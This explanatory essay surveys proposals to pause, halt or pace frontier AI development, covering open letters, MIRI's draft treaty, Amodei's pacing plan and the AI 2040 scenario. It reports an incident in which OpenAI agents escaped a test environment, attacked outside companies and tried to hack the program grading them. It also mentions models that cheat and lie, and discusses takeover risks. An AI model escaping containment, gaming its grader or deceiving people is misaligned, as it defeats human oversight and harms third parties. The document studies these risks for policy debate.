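# Slowing down frontier AI: whether a coordinated pause can work, and what optimism about human choice means

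## What a pause would be, and how the idea reached the AI companies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and also the work of building stronger ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its subsidiary Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI do most of that work, with Chinese developers close behind. Since the early 2020s, a growing number of people have argued that governments and companies should slow this work or stop it for a while. They fear that developers will build systems that nobody can control, or that make enormous harm easy, before anyone has found adequate safeguards. Their opponents reply that rivals would not join, that nobody could detect cheating, or that the delay would do more harm than good. People on both sides claim to be optimistic. Some mean that AI will probably turn out well, while others mean that people can make it turn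 out well by acting together.

### How developers build a frontier model

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude is essentially a very long list of numbers. Developers build one by adjusting those numbers until the model does what they want, which takes compute, data and algorithms. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity, and also the amount of calculation they perform. The data are mostly text and computer code, but also include images and problems with checkable answers. Algorithms are the methods for learning from the data, and better ones need less compute to produce the same ability.

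A training run uses all of this. In the first stage, pretraining, software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make the right prediction more likely. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. Further training then turns the model into a useful assistant. People or programs grade its attempts at tasks, and the software reinforces whatever got a high grade. Developers use this stage to teach skills such as programming and to work on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The company then tests the model for safety and often uses it internally before giving customers access.

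Building a model takes a lot of work besides the training run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) separates this work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean). By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. People still chose most of the problems. If AI also took over that part, and did the research that produces the next, stronger AI, progress would speed itself up, which is known as recursive self-improvement. In June Anthropic wrote that "we are not there yet". By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was "starting to happen" across the industry.

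### What a limit could apply to

One way to slow frontier AI development is to forbid training runs above a certain size, usually measured in compute. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned on dangerous technologies since 2014, wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers consider the total computation in a run a good proxy for how powerful the model will be. Such a limit doesn't restrict existing products or research, so algorithms can keep improving while the large runs are on hold.

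A limit on research would forbid certain experiments or restrict how much AI systems may work on their own successors. It would address the companies' current worries more directly, but it is harder to define because much of this work looks like ordinary programming.

Governments can also restrict how many advanced chips factories make or where sellers may ship them. The United States began restricting exports of these chips to China in October 2022. A chip limit slows everyone who depends on the supply, whatever they plan to use the chips for.

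Limits on release come last in the chain, and the US government tried them in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune. Such a limit keeps a model from the public but doesn't stop the company from using it internally, including for research on the next model.

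### Pause, moratorium, conditional pause, pacing

People often use "pause" loosely for proposals that differ in how the restraint begins and ends. Strictly, a pause is a halt to building more capable AI for a set time, after which work resumes unless someone renews the halt. The standard example is the six months that campaigners asked for in 2023. A moratorium, such as the prohibition on superintelligence that campaigners proposed in 2025, stays in force until someone decides to lift it. The difference matters mostly at the end, because people who want to extend a pause have to win the argument again, while under a moratorium those who want to restart work have to make the case.

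A conditional pause begins only when a stated danger sign appears, or ends only when developers meet a stated safety condition. The 2025 proposal sets conditions for its end, so it is both a moratorium and a conditional pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would base the decision to pause on tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. According to Nolan, OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a system reaches the "critical" tier of the company's own safety policy, until it can build better controls. Someone has to judge whether such a condition has been met, and in this case it was OpenAI itself. After a serious incident in July 2026, several outside experts thought OpenAI might have reached that tier, but the company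 did not confirm whether it had.

Pacing means letting development continue at a deliberately limited speed. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In his version, companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly wrote that progress will stay rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", in a post that the Associated Press quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

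### From a neglected idea to an open letter

For a long time, the people most afraid of AI worked on building it safely and made little effort to slow it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published on the website of the research group AI Impacts on 22 December 2022, Katja Grace complained that this community had "dismissed and ignored" the option of slowing down. Some of the reasons she had heard were strategic: a slowdown would hit the most careful developers hardest, and coordinating the whole world looked hopeless. Others were social, since many researchers who advanced AI were friends of the people who worried about it, and campaigning against their work felt like a betrayal. Grace did not insist on any particular measure. She objected to uneven standards, because the same people who thought a treaty absurdly ambitious were trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness.

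The idea reached the newspapers three months later. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), whose signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The request did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market, and the institute said it concerned "a very small pool of actors". Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists in the field. Musk signed it, as did more than 30,000 others within a year (Aguirre, *The Pause Letter*, 2024), though in the first days pranksters added some people's names without their knowledge.

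None of the leading companies stopped. Musk founded xAI that same year, and by March 2024 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Opus 3. The campaigners had guessed that the labs would privately welcome a pause but felt unable to take one alone. That may have been part of the reason they continued, but Amodei gives another. He still says a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling stronger ones.

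The next big appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, had a more distant target. Published on 22 October 2025, it calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Several companies say openly that they are trying to build it. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The statement does not specify who would judge either condition, or at what point a model on the way to superintelligence would fall under the ban.

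The letter drew attention for the range of people who signed it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, alongside the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 71,000 people have now signed, but the AI companies have again carried on with their work.

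### 2026

By Anthropic's figures, Claude could complete software tasks in March 2024 that take a person about four minutes, and two years later it could complete tasks that take twelve hours. On 4 June 2026 the company said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described this as the first explicit call by a frontier lab for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Anthropic's conditions were that several well-resourced labs in several countries would stop on the same terms, and that each could verify that the others were keeping the agreement. If they were met, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause too. It did not offer to pause first, because it thought a lone pause would mainly change who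 was in the lead.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, had escaped a closed test environment and attacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. One of the models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release, so a limit on release would not have applied to it. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* reports that Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and said OpenAI had stopped training the prototype.

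A week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world's leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They said competitive pressure made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together did not exist. Their one request was that the US government support international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

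The letter asks for the ability to slow down AI development, and signing it did not amount to asking anyone to use that ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed this point in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and many critics missed it. It also explains how people with such different views could sign. Among the OpenAI signatories Mowshowitz quotes, Leo Gao thinks that coordinating to slow down is a matter of survival, Micah Carroll wants to be able to enact even "an indefinite ban", and Vie McCoy is "not in favor of stopping". The signatures are therefore good evidence that people inside the labs are worried about speed, but rather poor evidence of what they would do about it.

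SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. Using a copy of that day's list, akrolsmir (2026) counted 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta in *Pacing the Frontier*, with 267 of the total anonymous. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, noted that there were 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories are a small minority of the workforce, about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, according to one rough count based on LinkedIn figures.

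The seniority of the signatories is more striking. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Notebookcheck reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, also signed. According to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, Altman did not sign but told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies.

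The heads of the companies went further in September. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic and had signed the July letter, left the industry and accused both firms of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace and outlining how companies and then governments might arrange it. Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thought the details needed refining but called the direction "correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). The four biggest labs all backed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz,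 2026).

They supported pacing, though, and in fairly general terms. The firmest commitment, which Anthropic and OpenAI both made, was to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown, having already argued in July that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". President Trump, asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, complained of "very negative forces" and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China.

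The debate has three main positions. Some people want to halt development of more powerful AI, or at least of superintelligence, until its builders can show that it is safe. Others, now including the heads of several leading labs, want development to continue at a limited speed under rules that bind all serious competitors. A third group opposes any coordinated slowdown because they expect it to hand the lead to rivals, concentrate power in a few institutions, or delay benefits that people need.

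## The case for stopping until safety is shown

People who want an open-ended halt disagree about how bad the danger is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has studied superintelligence for about two decades, expects it to wipe out humanity if developers build it with anything like today's methods. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on threats to human survival, is less certain. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of a July podcast interview, he thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion in AI abilities, and his median date for an AI capable of taking over the world is 2038. PauseAI (2024), a volunteer protest movement, demanded that nobody train a system more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build one safely and keep it under democratic control.

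They can all favour a halt because the argument for it doesn't need disaster to be likely:

1. Nobody can yet show that a superintelligence would be safe.
2. If it turned out not to be safe, people might never be able to undo the failure.
3. Anyone who wants to expose the whole world to such a risk must therefore show first that the risk is acceptably small.
4. Until the builders have shown this, they should stop building.

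*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes MIRI's case for the first step. Engineers can't predict from the numbers that make up a model how it will act in a situation unlike its training, or edit those numbers to give it a chosen goal. Developers haven't solved even much easier problems. Users can still talk models into producing things the developer tried to block, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie. More hopeful researchers have no proof to offer in reply. Reed (2026) interviewed the founder of Resolution, a new safety nonprofit, who thinks the companies' plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

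On the second step, Scher and colleagues accept that humanity could probably survive most of what people fear from AI, such as mass unemployment, cyberattacks or automated police states. Losing control to a superintelligence is different because the people who would have to repair the damage would be dead or powerless, so engineers couldn't make the technology safe in the usual way, by watching it fail and fixing it.

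Ord supports the third step with a calculation in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. Someone who is 99% sure that superintelligence is safe is still accepting 80 million deaths on average (1% of eight billion people), a toll he puts above that of the Second World War. A person who expects AI to cure most diseases could answer the calculation alone by counting the many lives AI would save. But Ord also asks for "normal evidentiary standards", the ones society already applies to people who impose large risks on strangers. That is harder to answer, because a drug company can't skip its trials by pointing out how many lives the drug would save if it worked.

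Some critics say the worry is premature. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, comparing it to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". That was easier to say before the OpenAI incident of July 2026. The more serious objection is to the last step of the argument, that development should stop until safety is shown. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%, so he can hardly think anyone has proved AI safe, yet he wants to pace development rather than halt it.

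The last step assumes that if the developers who accept the burden of proof stop, everyone else will too. Scher and colleagues concede that others might not. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that an agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would hold until the next competitor caught up, probably in a couple of years. The argument therefore supports a halt that covers everyone, and much of the dispute is about whether such a halt is possible.

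### Grace on giving up too early

In a 2022 essay, Grace accused AI safety researchers of uneven standards and argued that they had decided whether to try to slow AI down before thinking about it. She tentatively favoured trying, but mostly wanted to show that the usual reasons for dismissing the idea were weak.

The main one was that AI is an arms race, in which each side has to build because the other will. Grace describes an arms race as a game for two players. Building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, worth 10. Building then pays whatever the other player does. But suppose that any building at all carries a 50% chance of destroying everything both players own. On average, one player can then expect the following:

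| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player's best move is now to copy the rival, so two players who can reassure each other have no reason to race. With these payoffs, building is always the better choice when the chance of disaster is below 45% and never the better choice when it is above 90%.

Grace says she made the numbers up, and her result depends heavily on them. Many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and at that level her payoffs still produce an ordinary arms race. But in those payoffs, extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If it is ten times worse, the 45% threshold drops to about 8%, and a 10% risk is enough to make holding back sensible, provided the rival does the same. So the decision to race depends on both how likely extinction is and how much worse it would be than a Chinese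 (or American) victory.

In a more detailed model, she assumed a 7% chance that unaligned AI causes doom, a rival who spends nothing on safety, and safety research that helps the rival half as much as it helps the side that does it. The best choice was to put everything into safety, even though that side would certainly lose the race, because its research would make the winner's AI safer. She had little confidence in these models, but even less in the usual intuition about arms races.

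She had shorter answers to other objections:

- **The whole world will never coordinate.** Coordination doesn't always take a treaty. Almost everyone avoids eating sand, because they know it would do them no good, and a government that expected to lose power to AI would have a similar reason for caution. This works only as far as people agree about the danger, of course. Nobody thinks that eating sand might make them rich.
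- **Regulators don't understand AI.** They don't need to. Badly designed rules slow industries down all the time, and slowing something takes much less understanding than making it work.
- **It would betray friends in the labs.** Researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, she replied, and many of them share the worry.
- **It is impossible to convince enough people.** Grace had discussed the risk with Uber drivers and her therapist without much trouble. She also guessed that persuading the ten most relevant lab leaders would be enough for "a decent slow-down".

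The guess about lab leaders is now being tested, since the heads of the four biggest labs backed a slower pace in September 2026. Grace also listed valuable technologies that countries had held back for safety or ethical reasons, often without a formal agreement.

### Ord's moratorium

Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause, partly because a pause suggests that people want to reach superintelligence, only a little later. He compares a moratorium to deciding not to go skydiving. The decision has no expiry date, but you can change your mind if your child later shows you good evidence that skydiving is fine.

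He still signed the 2023 letter. It called for a pause of "at least" six months, which he took to mean until the effort matched the stakes. The letter quoted the Asilomar principles, an earlier set of AI guidelines, which say that people should plan for advanced AI with care proportionate to its importance. By Ord's account, Hassabis, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all signed those principles, yet in 2023 the labs' alignment teams had about ten people each.

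In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says the world would need safety and legitimacy before it lifted a moratorium, and he thinks both are missing. Safety means meeting the ordinary standards of evidence. Legitimacy means that at least half of the people on Earth think superintelligence is a good idea, and most of them haven't yet considered it. Without legitimacy, even a company with a flawless safety case would not be entitled to go ahead on behalf of everyone else.

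Both conditions are difficult to apply. It isn't clear who would ask the world's population, or how, and nobody asked it about the atomic bomb or the internet. Safety standards are normally met by running trials, but nobody can run a trial of superintelligence without building one, so the evidence would have to come from weaker systems. If that evidence can never be enough, a moratorium would in practice be permanent.

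Ord doesn't claim to know what the limit should be, but he suggests a ceiling on capabilities, a cap on how much they may rise in a year, or a cap on the compute companies use to automate AI research. He likes compute limits because legislators can specify them and inspectors can check them, but he thinks a panel of judges could rule on vaguer ones. He also suspects that a moratorium would get easier to keep as investors wrote off their losses and people got used to it, though he grants that it might provoke a backlash instead.

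### PauseAI and public pressure

PauseAI's demand has no end date either, despite the group's name. By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) was asking for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems" and no longer mentioned GPT-4, which other models had overtaken. It wants individual countries to act immediately, especially the United States, where most of the leading companies are. It also wants a global agreement, because it doesn't expect any country or company to give up its competitive position for long while others carry on.

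PauseAI plans to win a treaty by putting pressure on politicians. Its *Theory of Change* lists growing the movement, protesting and lobbying, with volunteers writing to politicians and meeting them. PauseAI considers even small protests worthwhile because the subject is new enough to attract good press coverage. In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch says that it wants to turn "loose public concern" into a political force, and that industry lobbying will win unless the public is deeply committed. The movement is still small for this task. In an undated budget, PauseAI reported about €90,000 in the bank and almost no paid workers.

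A pause on AI has some precedent. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* concludes that protesters brought about a de facto European moratorium on genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, despite lobbying that was probably heavier than AI campaigners faced when the study came out. It also warns that AI lobbying could grow quickly, so campaigners may already have lost that advantage.

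### MIRI's draft agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 shows what politicians would have to sign. It has fifteen articles and borrows heavily from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The United States and China would form an executive council, each with a veto, and try to bring in every other country. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without becoming a member, as it already does for nuclear material. Members could own AI chips under supervision, while non-members would normally be unable to buy any.

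The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a chip performs. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Their main limits are these:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
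| Training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training on a small scale | Below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Owner must keep it in a declared, monitored facility |

A cluster of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would be small enough to escape monitoring. It would take roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so it would be of little use for a forbidden training run. Governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but inspectors and intelligence agencies would check what they do.

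These limits are well below the amount of computation companies were already using to train models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that maximum. People could keep using those models but not train them much further.

Limits on compute would not work for long by themselves, because better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given ability about threefold each year. The 16-chip limit would have to shrink just as fast to give the same protection, and within three years it would be less than a single chip. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible.

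They therefore restrict research too, though they admit this is normally a bad idea. The draft's restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, and improvements to AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this work to forbid and which to allow under supervision. AI for specific purposes, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling or self-driving cars, would stay legal, and the same body could permit larger training runs for it.

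The harshest terms apply to countries that try to build superintelligence anyway. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities. To leave the agreement, a member would have to give twelve months' notice and give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. The others could still attack it if it then started building superintelligence. The United States and China seem unlikely to enforce this against each other, because both have nuclear weapons.

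Scher and colleagues wrote that neither government was worried enough to sign, so they sketched one possible path in six stages. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration and research on verification. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems, and warn each other before large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate the limits and test the inspections, and in the fourth the agreement would take effect. The fifth stage is the halt, which could last decades while researchers work on alignment and governments deal with problems such as unemployment and concentrated power. No one would build superintelligence until the sixth stage. Before then, Scher and colleagues would want an alignment field with years of success, wide agreement that its methods work, and a single development project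 under global monitoring.

A common objection to such a long halt is that AI could soon do the alignment research itself, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and those that can may already be too dangerous to trust with it.

They acknowledge that the agreement has drawbacks and could fail. It would give up useful AI, surrender America's lead, hurt financial markets and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. They expect a race to superintelligence to concentrate power far more, however. A country outside the agreement might build superintelligence, or a member might do so in secret. Leaders who suspected a secret project would have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to race. Because the draft leaves chips in existence,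 a country that openly broke the rules might not need long to build superintelligence. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend that time to a decade or more, but the world would lose the AI services it already uses. A new way of building AI that needed few chips could get around most of the limits.

Some of the draft's assumptions may also be out of date. It concentrates on training and lets people keep running existing models, which is safe only if those models can't do much AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models probably couldn't. They warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of its own development, governments would have to control what people run on their chips as well as what they train, which would be more intrusive and harder to verify. About a year later, Amodei wrote that AI had started to build its successors.

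## The case for a controlled slowdown

Many people share MIRI's fear of AI that builds its own successors but would rather slow development than stop it. Amodei argues for slowing it at length in two essays, published in September and November 2026.

### Why Amodei changed his mind about speed

Amodei asked what anyone would have done with the extra time from a pause in 2023. Studying the alignment of that year's weak models, he writes, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He believes that even one or two extra years of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

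In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much frontier models could threaten cybersecurity, and that biological risks might soon follow. By September, two more things had convinced him that the industry had to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was the OpenAI incident of July, which alarmed him because the agents had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

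The gold mine argument also supports stopping now. If researchers can learn so much from current models, they could study them for years without anyone building stronger ones. Amodei has other reasons for continuing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits, and he believes developers can build AI safely if they make the right choices. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

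### From three steps to a speed limit

The September essay contained a plan in three steps, which Amodei thinks governments and companies could take in a different order if necessary.

First, each frontier company would give employee-level access to outside evaluators from organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support for some of this, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement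 with authoritarian ones, above all China, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for similar steps across the industry. He also welcomes a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents.

On 30 November he went on to what he wants Congress to enact. His outline applies only to companies at or near the frontier and rests on five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises roughly as follows:

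1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government testers or licensed third parties would test the models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
4. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
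5. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum. He says that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

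The fourth principle is the most unusual because it acts directly on recursive self-improvement, the loop in which each new model helps build a better one. A compulsory wait sets a minimum length for each cycle. With a 90-day wait, no more than about four cycles fit into a year, however fast the AI works. The wait would make a year-long cycle a quarter longer. If AI cut the cycle to a month, the wait would make it four times as long. The rule would therefore slow an intelligence explosion far more than ordinary progress, at least where companies obeyed it.

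Anthropic has started with a much shorter wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It wants the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. More than 100 additional employees are moving to safety-related work, including some of the most senior people in capabilities research. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so Anthropic could still drop them.

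### A slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control. In July 2026 the group published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. *AI 2040* recommends a course of action but does not predict that it will happen. It assumes that the United States makes wise decisions, while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so.

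In this scenario, companies left alone would build superintelligence in 2030. Instead, in 2028 or 2029, an American president realises that the government has no control over the race and offers China a deal. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might accept because its leaders have similar fears about losing control and, since they are behind, an enforced tie would suit them. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, declare where the existing ones are, and move them to licensed data centres that each side's inspectors can audit. Companies stop training new models while the governments negotiate the details.

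Training resumes in the early 2030s. The existing American and Chinese companies build stronger models under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. People everywhere can use the results. As AI takes over most office jobs, the United States pays each citizen a dividend that grows from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Alexander himself calls this part of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy".

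In the mid-2030s the two countries halt again, this time with AI at about the level of the greatest human experts. They use these systems for alignment research. Nobody knows whether the systems are trustworthy, so the plan relies on containment. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, and keep ordinary policy for themselves. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander regards that date as a storytelling convenience and would wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs said they needed the time.

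Kokotajlo, in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, gives "buy time" as the plan's first principle and "total research transparency" as its second. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says companies would publish what happens in their frontier training centres, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. In *total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls this transparency the "beating heart" of the plan, because it is how the two countries would decide what to regulate. Each would see what the other's researchers were doing, and they could discuss banning anything either objected to, so they wouldn't have to foresee every dangerous experiment when they signed the deal. Publication would also speed up safety research and reduce the reward for racing,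 since a company could no longer keep a breakthrough to itself.

Open publication would also give a breakthrough to anyone running a secret project. A supporter of a full halt, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, argued that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may publish, much as the United States has restricted military radar research since the Second World War. Kokotajlo answered that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to them if politicians were willing and someone could reduce that harm. Another commenter noted that even with secrecy, if inspectors from both governments worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the algorithm and either could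 run it in secret.

The scenario proposes slowing algorithmic progress and getting most of the improvement from larger training runs, because a secret project can copy a published algorithm but can't easily hide a data centre the size of a city. One person who worked on the scenario would instead heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and guesses that this could often gain 15 to 30 years.

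### Why not go slower still?

Alexander thinks the biggest danger in going too slowly is that the deal would collapse. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. If an AI treaty collapsed before alignment was solved, the race would start again, perhaps in the middle of a political crisis.

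Secret projects would also have longer to succeed. The AI Futures Project assumes a country could hide about 1.5% of its chips and would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence with them. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving, until a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous model and inspectors could no longer find every violation. Alexander adds that people would remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent. He concludes that the world should use the time it gains within a decade or two.

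The first three dangers depend on the quality of the agreement, and a better agreement would justify a slower pace. The authors accept this and include a complete halt, "Plan S", as an alternative in their scenario. Kokotajlo told the halt supporter that it "might even be better than Plan A". There is good reason to choose Plan S if you expect the treaty to last and doubt that stronger AI would help much with alignment. Someone who expects the treaty to break within ten years has good reason to want the alignment research finished before then. Scher and colleagues also doubt that a treaty is secure, but they would still rather halt than rely on advanced AI for that research.

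### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

A ceiling that rises in steps needs a unit of measurement. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that he thinks most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that the later stages of training mainly harness that intelligence.

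To calculate perplexity, researchers take a text the model has not seen and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln *p* over the text, and the perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

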